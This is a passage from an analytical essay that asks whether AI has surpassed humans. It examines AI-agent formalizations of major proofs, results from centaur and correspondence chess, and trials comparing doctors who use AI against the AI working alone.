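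In November Anthropic published a second run, done without the researcher or the platform. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, describes 1,000 agents with no internet access, one leading the other 999. They shared their work through an ordinary database. Nobody steered them, though the software sent the lead agent 19 automatic reminders of the time left. They finished in 28.7 hours with a proof one-seventh as long as the first.

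These agents began with more help, however. Anthropic gave them 60 statements to prove, consisting of the theorem itself and 59 milestones on the way to it. It also supplied the definitions those statements use, a one-sentence sketch of the route, and 47 lemmas (smaller results) that the August agents had already proved. Choosing the right milestones is a large part of planning a formalization. The August agents had worked out most of the plan as they went, with a person present, whereas the November agents were given a plan and ran with nobody present. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the announcement of the finished model, lists formalizing the proof "in 30 hours" among the model's feats, but that line does not mention the plan.

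### Thirty-one contributors and the enormous theorem

The classification of finite simple groups lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which runs to about 15,000 pages. According to Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the company's engineers and mathematicians "directed swarms of dozens of AI agents" for 24 days to formalize the classification in about 43.1 million lines of Lean.

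"Directed" could mean anything from setting priorities to working out arguments, but people clearly had a larger part here than in either Fermat run. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues credit 31 people, eight of them for mathematical contributions, and show the blueprint the agents received at the start. The published proof also needed repair. Axiom reports 34 noteworthy places where the formal proof had to depart from the literature, the most serious in the argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem.

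According to 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), a Chinese news report on that repair, the AI found a counterexample showing that one step in a 1986 paper was false. Axiom then worked with the group theorists Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon on a new theorem to close the gap, building on a theory Solomon developed in 1976. If this account is right, the AI found the error, and people and AI fixed it together.

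### Whose achievement?

A single project can show at most that machines have mastered one demanding task, so it cannot satisfy a definition that covers every task. Whether it shows that machines have mastered even the one task depends on what counts as aid.

The definitions of HLMI and full automation both require "unaided machines". A good rule for what counts as aid would exclude help that does part of the task and allow help that only specifies it. Counting every human remark as aid would be too strict, because human workers take instructions too, and we wouldn't say a client helped build a house by asking for the kitchen to be finished first. It would also disqualify the August proof because of a few remarks about priorities. Under the more lenient rule, the mathematics of the proof is an AI achievement. The project as a whole is a team achievement, because people worked out why the agents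 were failing and reorganised them, which would be a manager's work on a human project.

The November run is an AI achievement under the same rule if the task is defined as "carry out this plan" rather than "formalize Fermat's Last Theorem". The 47 lemmas were a form of aid, but earlier machines had proved them, so they need not count against machines in general. They do count against the claim that this team did the whole job in 28.7 hours. The classification is a team achievement, and would remain one even if the agents wrote every line of Lean.

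HLMI also requires machines to be cheaper than human workers. The November agents produced about two billion tokens, the fragments of text in which AI companies measure output. At the finished model's public price of $40 per million tokens, that output would cost roughly $80,000. Reading their instructions and one another's work would add to that, perhaps by a lot, as would the computers they ran on. Several years of a mathematician's time could still easily cost more.

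The 2019 definition has no "unaided" clause, so all three projects could count as things machines can do. Its human standard gives little guidance, though, since hardly anybody in 2019 had a paid job formalizing proofs on this scale. The same survey's milestone for mathematics is more demanding, because a machine must "routinely and autonomously" prove theorems good enough for top journals and must also come up with the theorems. Neither Fermat run tests that ability, because the theorem is centuries old and its proof was already in print. Anthropic itself contrasts the August result with AI work on the Riemann hypothesis, which produced new mathematics. Axiom's project produced a new theorem, but apparently with human partners.

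The 2026 panel's definition also requires commercial availability. The August agents ran on an internal research model, so their proof wouldn't count even if they had received no human direction. The November agents used an early version of a model that Anthropic has since put on sale, so their run is better evidence for that milestone. The definition doesn't specify how much human direction a system may receive while it outperforms a professional, so a panellist could decide either way on Axiom's agents.

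All these verdicts treat human direction as help for the machine. If HLMI instead compares machines with workers who have current AI, Axiom's staff are the workers, and an unaided machine has to beat their 24 days with dozens of agents. The project then raises the standard for HLMI instead of helping to meet it. For Fermat's Last Theorem, the corresponding test would compare 1,000 agents working alone with 1,000 agents directed by a mathematician, with both groups given the same starting material. Anthropic's two runs can't replace that test because they differed in models, number of agents and starting material.

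## Centaur chess: how large the team's advantage was and how it disappeared

Mathematics still lacks contests between machines alone and machines directed by a person, but chess has a long record of them. An engine is a chess program playing or analysing on its own, and a centaur is a human and an engine playing as one team. Since 2005, centaurs and engines have met in the same tournaments often enough to give a rough estimate of how much the human added.

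### Deep Blue and the first partnerships

Chess programs overtook ordinary players long before they overtook the champion. In *Garry Kasparov's Deep Thinking*, a review of Kasparov's book, Collins reports Kasparov's estimate that by 1977 machines were better than all but the top 5% of humans. Kasparov was the reigning world champion when he lost a six-game match 3½–2½ in May 1997 to Deep Blue, an IBM supercomputer that evaluated 200 million moves a second.

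A one-point lead over six games is weak evidence of superiority. *The Chess Master and the Computer* (Kasparov, 2010) recalls that Kasparov tied two matches in 2003 against programs running on commercially available servers. By 2010, a $50 program for a home computer could crush most grandmasters, the holders of the game's highest title. Engines therefore passed the best unaided human in 1997 or some years later, depending on how convincing a win one requires.

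After his defeat, Kasparov proposed Advanced Chess, in which humans and computers play as partners. He played the first such match against the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in June 1998. According to History of Information's *The First "Advanced" or "Freestyle" or "Centaur" Human & Computer Chess Event*, each player had an hour per game. They could consult a database of past games in the third and fourth games, and an engine but no database in the other four. The match ended 3–3.

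Both players had the same kind of help, so the score can't show whether a grandmaster with an engine was better than the engine alone. The Spanish player Juan Molina, writing online as Ozymandias (2019), points out that the players in the 1998 match never had the engine and the database together, so it wasn't quite centaur chess in the later sense. León held similar events until 2002.

### Two amateurs with three computers

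Freestyle chess dropped these restrictions. Entrants could use any engines, computers, databases and human helpers, or let an engine play by itself. Between 2005 and 2008, the PAL Group of Abu Dhabi sponsored eight such tournaments online, known as the PAL/CSS events.

The prize money in 2005 attracted several groups of strong grandmasters, each working with several computers at once, according to Kasparov's essay, quoted in The Laboratorium's *Passages to Ponder, Chess Edition* (2010). The winners, who played as "ZackS", were two American amateurs with three computers. Kasparov credited their skill in "coaching" the machines to look deeply into particular positions. Los Thunderlads' *Garry Kasparov on the role of computers in the future of chess* quotes his conclusion that a weak player who works well with a machine can outperform a powerful computer playing by itself. He found it more surprising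 that such a team could also outperform a strong player who used a machine less well.

One tournament is a small basis for such a general rule, especially when the entrants had different computers and engines. Later events support the rule's second half better than its first. Nickel reports in *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* that about 20 titled players entered the sixth PAL/CSS tournament, but "once again" no grandmaster scored the 5.5 points out of 8 needed in practice to qualify. Rybka, an engine running on 32 processors, outshone the few experienced freestyle players who did qualify. A strong computer alone could therefore do very well, at least in a short qualifying event.

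In *Artificial intelligence and the changing sources of competitive advantage*, Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023) compared ordinary, centaur and engine chess tournaments. They found that engines replaced the skills that win ordinary games, while a new skill, working well with engines, began to separate good centaurs from bad ones. That would explain how two amateurs could beat grandmasters. It also means that a baseline for AI-assisted humans can be inaccurate if the tester recruits the best unaided performers, who may not be the best at using the AI.

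### What the person did

Engines were very strong by 2014, and most of the tasks that *The Freestyle Battle 2014* (Nickel, 2014) lists for the person concern how to use the engines rather than which move to play. Arno Nickel, a correspondence chess grandmaster, directed the tournament of that name. The person decides how long to spend on each move, which lines to examine more deeply, and whether the engine should concentrate on one line or compare several. The person also runs different engines side by side and chooses between two moves when the engines rate them as equal.

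Another task is choosing the opening. An engine starts the game from an opening book, a file of prepared moves, and tends to repeat itself until someone changes the file. Alvin Alcala, a Filipino engineer who finished second in 2014, exploited this against Akhtar, an entrant whose engine played automatically. *Portrait of Alvin Alcala* (Ang, 2014) reproduces his notes on the game. He had studied an earlier game in which another player beat Akhtar's French Defence, and he chose a line leading to a blocked pawn structure that he thought engines don't normally understand. Akhtar's engine departed from the earlier game on move 15, but Alcala followed the same plan and gave checkmate on move 86.

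A game from round 9 shows how a human can direct an engine's analysis. Erdogan Günes, playing Black, could have won with a queen check, but several engines rated the position after it as a draw or close to one. The win required a rook sacrifice with no visible return until about ten moves later. Nickel later tested how long engines took to find the check. On his computer, Houdini 4 took 80 minutes to first rate the check as the best move, and Stockfish took three minutes. But after Nickel entered the check and the three obvious moves that followed, Stockfish found the rook sacrifice in about half a minute.

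So a person could find the win without calculating it, by stepping the engine a little way into the winning line. Günes didn't do this. He thought for three and a half minutes, trusted the engines' low evaluation of the check, and exchanged pieces into a drawn ending. His opponent had meanwhile noticed on his own screen that a third engine, Komodo, had detected the danger.

Human involvement also had disadvantages. Centaurs spent time operating their software, while an engine playing automatically lost no time this way and could keep calculating during the opponent's turn. People also clicked on the wrong square. Molina (2014), in *Ozymandia on the Importance of Blunders*, lists five games in which an error outside normal play clearly changed the result, and ten more in which it may have done so. Most of the errors were mouse slips or mistaken inputs, and a few were engine bugs or needless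 resignations. In one drawn position, a mistaken input allowed immediate checkmate.

### Judging the moves instead of the results

The computer scientist Kenneth Regan tried to measure the centaurs' advantage from the quality of their moves. For *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, he used Stockfish 4, released in August 2013, to analyse 850 performances from the PAL/CSS tournaments and 849 by computers playing alone in the same years. He ranked the performances by the share of moves that matched Stockfish's choice, by the average loss per move in Stockfish's evaluation, and by that average after adjusting each loss for how one-sided the position was.

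Freestyle entrants took 85 of the top 100 places in the first ranking, but they did slightly worse than the computers in the two rankings by error.

The error rankings are hard to interpret because the players had different amounts of time. Many of the best computer performances came from matches that allowed two hours for the first 40 moves and more time after that. The freestyle games allowed 60 to 90 minutes for the whole game, plus 15 to 30 seconds per move. With equal time, a centaur might have made fewer errors than an engine.

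Stockfish also rarely spent more than 20 seconds evaluating a move, much less time than the players had. If a team found a good move that Stockfish needed several minutes of analysis to rate highly, Regan's method would count the move as an error. Regan replies that a quick analysis can still detect differences in overall quality, much as a coarse net can be used to compare how many particles two bodies of water contain.

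The result on matching moves also has a weakness. A team that follows the majority opinion of several engines will probably often agree with one more engine, whether or not the majority is right. This problem was worse in an earlier version of the study, which used Rybka 3 as the judge when many of the teams had played with earlier versions of Rybka, so Regan repeated the work with Stockfish. The study modestly supports the view that centaurs played differently from engines, but it doesn't establish that they played better.

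### Ninety-six games in 2014

The best direct evidence comes from the Freestyle Battle of 2014, in which 30 invited players each played every other player once, with 90 minutes per game plus 15 seconds per move. Before each round, they chose whether to play as a centaur or let an engine play automatically. Sixteen always played as centaurs, and nine more mostly did.

After 18 of the 29 rounds, Nickel counted 96 games between a centaur and an engine. The centaurs had won 24, drawn 59 and lost 13. With one point for a win and half a point for a draw, that gave them 53.5 points out of 96, or about 56%.

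Chess players usually express such a lead in Elo points, after the rating system designed by the physicist Arpad Elo. If one player is rated D points above another, the stronger player's expected score per game is

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

Two players with equal ratings are each expected to score 50%. A player rated 200 points higher than the opponent is expected to score 76%, and one rated 800 points higher, 99%. In *AI has mastered chess, so humans are changing the rules of the game*, Jacobs puts Stockfish's current rating nearly 800 points above the peak rating of Magnus Carlsen, the strongest human player. That gap is approximate, because engines and people mostly earn their ratings in separate pools.

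The centaurs scored 53.5 out of 96, or 0.557, which corresponds to an Elo lead of about 40 points. Nickel doesn't give this conversion, but it follows from solving the formula for D, which gives D = 400 × log₁₀(s / (1 − s)), where s is the score as a fraction.

Much of this could be due to chance. Individual game results had a standard deviation of about 0.305 points, so the average over 96 games has a standard error of 0.305/√96, or 0.031. A 95% interval therefore runs from about 50% to 62%, or from no advantage to a lead of about 84 Elo points. This range is a little too narrow because it treats the games as independent. The same few engines played many of them, and a centaur who had seen an engine lose could copy the winner, as Alcala did.

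The centaurs were also lucky to have White, which has the advantage of moving first, in 54 of the 96 games. They scored 65% with White and 44% with Black, and 20 of their 24 wins came with White. Weighting the two colours equally gives them a score of about 54% (95% interval about 49% to 60%), a lead of roughly 31 points. Nickel concludes from the colour split that the centaurs' advantage lay mainly in the opening, and that it almost disappeared when they gained nothing there.

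The score also depended on which engine they were playing.

| Engine playing alone | Games | Centaur wins | Draws | Engine wins | Centaurs' score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | 48 | 14 | 26 | 8 | 56% |
| Cryptic | 30 | 4 | 22 | 4 | 50% |
| Houdini 4 | 13 | 5 | 8 | 0 | 69% |
| Komodo | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 50% |
| All | 96 | 24 | 59 | 13 | 56% |

Cryptic was a private engine that two entrants from Abu Dhabi ran on machines with far more processor cores than the four or six in a typical entrant's computer. The centaurs had no lead against it, but 30 games are too few to tell a true score of 50% from one of 56%, so this result doesn't show that better hardware could replace the person. Nickel does think hardware was probably the reason for Cryptic's strong results elsewhere.

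Anson Williams and three teammates, playing as Intagrand, won the tournament with 20.5 points out of 29. Alcala, who played alone, scored 19.5, according to The Week in Chess' *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014* (2014). The final table ranks entrants by total score and doesn't separate the rounds they played as centaurs from those they left to an engine, so it can't be used to extend Nickel's count to the end of the event. A centaur's victory also doesn't mean very much, because five-sixths of the players were usually centaurs.

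### An engine finishes first

The last large sponsored tournament, the Ultimate Challenge of 2017, had many more engine players. An engine called Zor finished first, and the best centaur, Thomas_A_Anderson, was third.

After 20 rounds, Zor was only half a point ahead of three centaurs, with 11.5 points to their 11. These scores, which Ozymandias published in *IC Ultimate Challenge Tour 2017*, are corrected for disconnections and obvious slips. The draw rates imply that Zor had won three games and drawn 17, while each of these centaurs had won two and drawn 18.

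Ozymandias thought Zor had been fortunate in its opponents. Two of those it met in the first 12 rounds were rated more than 200 points lower, and the second repeated 26 moves of an opening that had already lost to Zor four rounds earlier. Its operator had apparently been too busy to change the engine's opening book. Ozymandias was competing himself, so his complaint deserves some caution, but when a single win separates first place from third, an unchanged opening book could decide the order.

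The scores of the whole field are more informative. In the same list, all the entries marked as centaurs scored 209.5 points from 425 appearances, or 49%. Games between two centaurs and the pairing of players with similar scores both pull this figure towards 50%. Ozymandias also found that the server had recorded the wrong playing mode for several games. Even so, there is no sign of the lead that centaurs had held three years earlier.

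### Correspondence chess runs out of wins

If people can still improve on an engine's choice of move, correspondence chess is where it should show, because players have days for each move and the International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) allows them to use engines. But every serious competitor has an engine, so the results compare centaurs with each other, not with engines playing alone.

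Wins were once common in correspondence chess. Draws made up 26% of games in the first world championship, 32% in the second and 41% in the third, according to the championship table from CCLA, an American correspondence chess organisation. Hans Berliner won the fifth with 12 more wins than losses.

The American player Jon Edwards won the 32nd championship, which ran from 2020 to 2022, with only two more wins than losses. One of the wins resulted from a clerical error. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Edwards (2023) describes how he had previously beaten strong opponents by out-researching them. In 2017, for example, he defeated the reigning Russian correspondence champion with a new twelfth move that appeared to lose a piece. He had prepared the move before the game, coming up with the idea himself and confirming it with a computer.

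Edwards blames the change on engines that evaluate positions with neural networks, which became much stronger in the two years before he wrote. A game from his own championship shows how hard it had become to win with a human plan. He planned to make his opponent advance a particular pawn three times, after which he could double his rooks and break through. Forcing the first advance took 37 moves. He believed he could force the second, but this would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, which allows a player to claim a draw. He tried something else, but the game was still drawn.

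No game in the next final was won on the board, and ten players share the title. Tani (2025), in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*, records 126 draws in 136 games. The other ten games counted as wins only because one competitor, the former champion Aleksandr Dronov, died during the event.

The 34th final began in December 2024 with 15 players, because the ICCF couldn't find 17 who were qualified and willing. Tani (2026) reports that by 23 August 2026 the players had finished 54% of the games, or about 57 of 105, all of them draws. The ICCF has looked for remedies. *ICCF tries to value draws*, a discussion begun by Uski, mentions an experimental tournament in which the organisers impose the opening moves, as engine tournaments do to avoid constant draws. A proposal for a separate division without engines failed to win majority support in the federation's rules committee, according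 to the ICCF's *Report of the Rules Director*.

These draws show that differences between human players now hardly affect the result. They are weaker evidence that a person adds nothing to an engine, since no final has included an engine playing alone. But if human guidance still made a large difference, the best players should occasionally beat the others.

### Did the teams lose to the engines?

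People often tell this history as a defeat. Business Insider's *Humans Are On The Verge Of Losing One Of Their Last Big...* summarised a 2013 blog post by the economist Tyler Cowen, whose book *Average Is Over* had used freestyle chess as a model for future work. Cowen had come to think that engines were becoming too good for a human partner to help much. The article made a stronger claim, that humans "still lose out" even with a computer on their side.

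Within months, the centaurs in the Freestyle Battle were scoring 56% against engines. Ang wrote in April 2014 that man and machine together would "still beat Machine anytime". That was an overstatement in the other direction, since the engines had avoided defeat in three-quarters of their games. In a 2017 conversation with Cowen, Kasparov was still confident that a centaur with a suitable human operator could outperform the best computers.

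The writer Gwern Branwen took the opposite view in an online comment, which avturchin (2018) reposted in *Gwern about centaurs*. Gwern argued that the centaur era lasted "barely a decade" and that the human had become a "net liability". Ajeya Cotra similarly describes the human partner as deadweight.

The tournament results support part of this. The centaurs' lead was probably real but small in 2014, and it had disappeared by 2017. But no tournament shows engines beating centaurs by a clear margin. The winning engine in 2017 finished half a point ahead of the best centaurs after 20 games, and neither event gave the two sides equal hardware or opening books. A proper test would use the same engine, computer, book and time limit with and without a person, and the team could always choose to play the engine's move.

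People are most plausibly a "net liability" in faster games, where they lose time and misplace pieces. In correspondence chess, their involvement does no visible harm, because nobody loses. In Cotra's terms, chess is clearly past parity, but the results don't show supremacy, which would mean that engines play better without people.

The date when AI surpassed humans at chess therefore shifts by at least twenty years depending on whether the humans can use engines. The usual date for surpassing the best unaided human is 1997. For humans with engines, it would be 2017 at the earliest, and only if drawing level counts as surpassing.

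### Does the pattern apply to other work?

Cowen and Kasparov offered centaur chess as an encouraging model for human work with machines, so its decline looks like a warning. Commenting on avturchin's post, norswap objected that one can't generalise from "bounded-options full-information games" to all human activity. Gwern replied that in that case Cowen and Kasparov shouldn't have generalised from chess when they liked what it implied.

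That is a fair criticism of Cowen and Kasparov, but it doesn't answer norswap. If chess is a poor guide to other work, it was also a poor guide when centaurs were winning. Whether the comparison holds for a given job depends on whether that job shares the features of chess that made the human unnecessary.

Chess has a fixed goal, so the human on a centaur team doesn't have to decide what to aim for or explain to the engine what a customer wanted. At the insurance company, somebody has to decide how generously to read an ambiguous policy, and better calculation alone won't settle that. A person's contribution to that decision is also hard to test, because writing an agreed answer key requires making the decision beforehand.

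In chess, both players can also see the whole board, whereas in most jobs the person may know something the machine doesn't. A claims handler who phones a customer might learn that the reported flood was a burst pipe, which could change whether the policy covers the damage. The handler then improves on the AI's decision even if the AI reasons better from the same file. This advantage could disappear as soon as the company lets the AI phone customers, even if the AI's reasoning doesn't improve.

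The correspondence results suggest that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, though nobody has proved it. A player can make some small inaccuracies without reaching a lost position, so once both sides play well enough, a slightly better player still only draws. Human skill could therefore still improve some moves without ever changing a result.

Many jobs have no such ceiling, or a much higher one. A program can nearly always be made faster or easier to maintain, and there is always another theorem to prove. Small human improvements might therefore remain visible for longer than they did in chess. But without a ceiling, machines could also far outperform any team whose human member slows it down, and that team would lose to the machines instead of drawing with them.

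Chess players also learn quickly whether their judgement was good. A centaur who overrules the engine and loses finds out the same day, and can replay the game to see where it went wrong. A doctor who overrules an AI's diagnosis may not learn who was right for years, if ever. People in such jobs could keep overruling the AI long after doing so had stopped helping, or they could stop too early.

Even fields that follow the same pattern as chess may do so on a different schedule. "Barely a decade" fits the period from the first PAL/CSS tournament in 2005 to the Freestyle Battle in 2014, but the period is longer if one starts from Deep Blue. Gwern thinks the period would have been shorter if anyone had seriously funded computer chess after 1997. Kasparov recalls that IBM shut down its project soon after the match and that other chess projects lost their sponsors. AI companies are now investing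 enormous sums in systems that write software, so an estimate based on chess could be much too long for programming.

Edwards goes further than Gwern in one respect, and expects accountants, doctors, lawyers and even taxi drivers to come under pressure within a decade because correspondence chess did. But correspondence chess is in trouble because nobody can win, which is a problem only for a contest. Clients wouldn't mind if every accountant filed a flawless tax return, but they might well object to paying an accountant for a return that software could complete just as well for less.

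## Can an AI beat a human who has the same AI?

A centaur can always play the engine's move, so it may seem that no engine could do better than a centaur with the same engine. The argument works for any task, and it has four premises:

1. The person has the same AI as the one that works alone.
2. The person may defer, which means adopting the AI's answer.
3. Deferring costs nothing.
4. The person overrides the AI, replacing its answer with another, only when this improves the result.

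If all four are true, a person with the AI never does worse than the AI alone. The AI can then at best tie with people who have it, so the strongest possible milestone is that the human adds nothing.

The conclusion follows, and any tester can let people defer to the AI. But people may get worse answers from the same AI than it gives on its own, deferring still takes paid time, and people often override the AI when it is right. In many experiments, people using an AI have done worse than the AI alone.

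### How many right answers a person can afford to spoil

Suppose the AI is right with probability a. The person spoils a share c of its right answers and repairs a share f of its wrong ones. The team's score is then

a(1 − c) + (1 − a)f.

At the insurance company, the new system gets 80 claims in 100 right. If the handlers wrongly change 5% of those, they lose four, and if they correct half of the 20 wrong ones, they gain ten. That gives 86, the score in the example.

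The person improves on the AI only if she corrects more answers than she spoils, so c must be less than f(1 − a)/a. This limit falls quickly as the AI improves, because there are more right answers to spoil and fewer wrong ones to correct. The table assumes that she corrects half of the wrong answers.

| AI alone | Share of right answers she can spoil before she lowers the score | Team's score if she spoils 5% |
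|---|---|---|
| 80% | 12.5% | 86.0% |
| 90% | 5.6% | 90.5% |
| 95% | 2.6% | 92.8% |
| 99% | 0.5% | 94.6% |

A handler with the same habits would raise the accuracy of the weakest of these systems by six points and lower that of the strongest by more than four. Her overrides would stop improving accuracy once the AI was right about 91% of the time. She could override the AI less often, but then she would probably correct fewer of its mistakes. A better AI's remaining mistakes may also be harder to spot, unless it gets better at flagging the answers it is unsure of.

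In experiments, the result also depends on how good the AI is. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, how well an AI did alone, and how well the two did together. The person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems. Differences are given as Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores.

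Human-AI teams beat people working alone by 0.64, but they fell short of the better of the two working alone, human or AI, by 0.23 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39). The team beat both by 0.46 when the people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better.

One set of experiments shows the contrast across two tasks, using the same interface and participant pool, with the AI equally accurate on both. The AI was right 73% of the time at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. On the reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was still below the AI's own score. On the birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

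Most of those experiments predate ChatGPT and its rivals. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the exercise for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. Across 420 papers, people with AI again beat people without it, by 0.53, and again did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, by 0.35. The agents may have misread some papers, since the researchers checked only 30 at each stage. More fundamentally, only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included a score for the AI alone, so most research on working with AI can't show whether the person improved on the AI.

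### Doctors who score below their own AI

Some medical trials give a closer look at what goes wrong. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 American doctors an hour to diagnose up to six cases based on real patients. All of them could use their normal references, and half could also use GPT-4. Graders who didn't know who had written each answer gave points for plausible diagnoses, evidence for and against them, and sensible next steps. The median score was 76% for doctors with GPT-4 and 74% for those without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

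The trial estimated that GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than doctors who didn't have it. The medians for GPT-4 alone (92%) and doctors using it (76%) also happen to be 16 points apart. The trial's estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 2 to 30 points, partly because GPT-4 produced only 18 graded answers.

It isn't clear that the doctors really had the same AI. The researchers had refined their prompt over several rounds, whereas the doctors wrote their own, and more than half of them used such tools less than once a month or had hardly ever tried one. They may have received worse answers than the ones that scored 92%, and may also have ignored good ones. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, notes that the trial tested neither explanation. Members of the public also did worse with a language model than the model did alone in *Reliability of LLMs as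 medical assistants for the general public*, a randomised study with 1,298 participants and ten medical scenarios.

In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) tried to solve the problem with better software. Seventy doctors pasted each case into a version of GPT-4 that was instructed to form its own view, compare it with the doctor's and point out disagreements. Doctors who consulted it first scored 85%. Those who began by answering without it, using ordinary references, scored 75%, then 82% after seeing its opinion. GPT-4 alone scored 87% according to the results section and 90% according to the abstract. Neither group of doctors scored significantly lower than GPT-4 alone, but with only 30 graded answers from the AI, the trial could easily have missed a gap of a few points.

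In the transcripts from this trial, the AI's supposedly independent analysis also seemed to lean towards the doctors' answers when they gave them first. So a doctor can change the quality of the AI's advice just by telling it what she thinks, and the premise that both sides have the same AI fails even if the software is identical.

Training people to use an AI helps, but it hasn't closed the gap between them and the AI alone. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* describes a trial in Pakistan in which 58 doctors scored 71.4% with a language model and 42.6% without one. The model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who used it. According to LUMS, the university in Lahore whose researchers led the trial, the model was GPT-4o, and every doctor had received 20 hours of training that covered how to recognise its mistakes. The doctors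 outscored the model in 31% of cases, which involved warning signs and context that it had missed. If they could have identified those cases beforehand and deferred to the model on the rest, they would have beaten it comfortably.

The most informative trial used a newer model, GPT-5, which OpenAI has since replaced. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) tested 97 participants, mostly kidney specialists. Those without AI listed the correct diagnosis among their top three in 37.2% of answers. Those who saw GPT-5's suggestions did so in 57.5%, and GPT-5 alone did so in 77.1%. The suggestions were fixed in advance, so poor prompting can't explain why assisted participants scored almost 20 points lower than GPT-5 alone.

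Wrong suggestions did little harm. Of the 69 answers that participants first got right, only one became wrong after a wrong suggestion. Participants lost far more by not adopting good suggestions. When they were wrong at first and GPT-5 was right, they corrected only 85 of 178 answers.

In the formula, the other 93 count as spoiled, because deferring to GPT-5 would have given the right answer. Even if GPT-5 was also right on all 69 answers that participants had right at the start, they spoiled 93 out of 247, or 38%. With an AI that is right 77.1% of the time, someone who repairs half of its mistakes can spoil only about 15% of its right answers before doing worse than the AI alone.

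### Teams that beat their AI

*Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* (Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which medical students using GPT-4o outperformed GPT-4o alone. The trial gave 34 German students three written cases, GPT-4o and a standard opening prompt. Their main diagnosis was right in 77.5% of answers, against 71.6% for GPT-4o alone and 32.4% for another 34 students who had only ordinary resources. The students using GPT-4o turned 8 of its 73 right answers into wrong ones (11%). The totals imply that they corrected 14 of its 29 wrong answers (48%), for a net gain of six right answers out of 102.

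That gain came from a single patient. GPT-4o made 28 of its 29 mistakes on a 20-year-old woman with rheumatoid arthritis, usually because it diagnosed a juvenile form of arthritis. After consulting GPT-4o, the students got her diagnosis right 18 times out of 34, compared with six times for GPT-4o alone. But the same students had been right 25 times before they consulted it. On the other two patients, GPT-4o was right 67 times out of 68, and the students who used it were right 61 times.

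The students beat the AI on a case that most of them could already solve, and its advice made them worse at it. Some overrode it well, including two who asked GPT-4o about the age limit for juvenile arthritis and then kept their own, correct diagnosis. They had found a fact that settled the disagreement, which is a better reason to override the AI than feeling confident.

A result from outside medicine is more encouraging. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), optimisation software recommended how much stock to order. In two arrangements, either a person or a language model then made the decision. In the third, the model responded to the recommendation and a person made the final decision. These teams averaged 0.534 on the study's measure of performance, about 10% more than the 0.484 for the better of the other two. People who order stock soon find out whether they ordered too much,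 which may have helped them learn when not to follow the model's advice.

How much a person could add depends on how often she is right when the AI is wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5-mini, a small version of GPT-5, and more than 420 online recruits on questions about general knowledge, long documents and deception. The AI was right on 68.9% of the questions. The people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9%, so always choosing the correct answer when either had it would have scored about 78%. Choosing between them based on each side's confidence scored 69.3%, 0.4 points more than the AI alone.

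Xu and colleagues also showed people the AI's two most likely answers on the questions where it was least confident. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. The AI alone scored 37.7%, so people with its help led by less than one of the 122 test questions. They improved mainly by accepting correct suggestions and did not get significantly better at catching mistakes.

### Why confidence is a poor guide to overriding

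*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves that when a person and an AI answer yes-or-no questions by following whichever of them is more confident, they can fail to outperform the better of the two alone, even if both are calibrated. For a calibrated predictor, the answer turns out to be yes in 90% of the cases where it gives yes a 90% probability, for instance.

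Suppose the insurance system and a handler each judge whether the policy covers the loss in 45 claims.

| Claims | System | Handler | Who is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 90% sure of cover | 90% sure of cover | Both |
| 4 | 90% sure of cover | 80% sure of no cover | Handler |
| 4 | 80% sure of no cover | 90% sure of cover | System |
| 1 | 80% sure of no cover | 80% sure of no cover | Neither |

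Both are perfectly calibrated. Each is right on 36 of the 40 claims where it is 90% sure and on four of the five where it is 80% sure, so each alone gets 40 of the 45 right. If they always follow whichever is more confident, they get only 36 right, because the more confident one is wrong every time they disagree.

Every fixed rule for combining two such predictions, including averaging, has the same problem. Unless the rule in effect always follows the same party, it will do worse than the less accurate of the two in some situations. The only safe exception is to switch to the other party when that party is completely certain, and 95% sure isn't enough. This supports a modest role for the handler, who might overrule the system only when it has plainly misread the date on a policy.

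The theorem shows that such rules can fail, but not that they usually do. Peng and colleagues explain that people can do better if they use past cases to learn where each side tends to be right. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) reports that in image recognition, pairs gained 5.8% when the person and the AI differed most in how well each could tell its right answers from its wrong ones, and 2.1% when they differed least.

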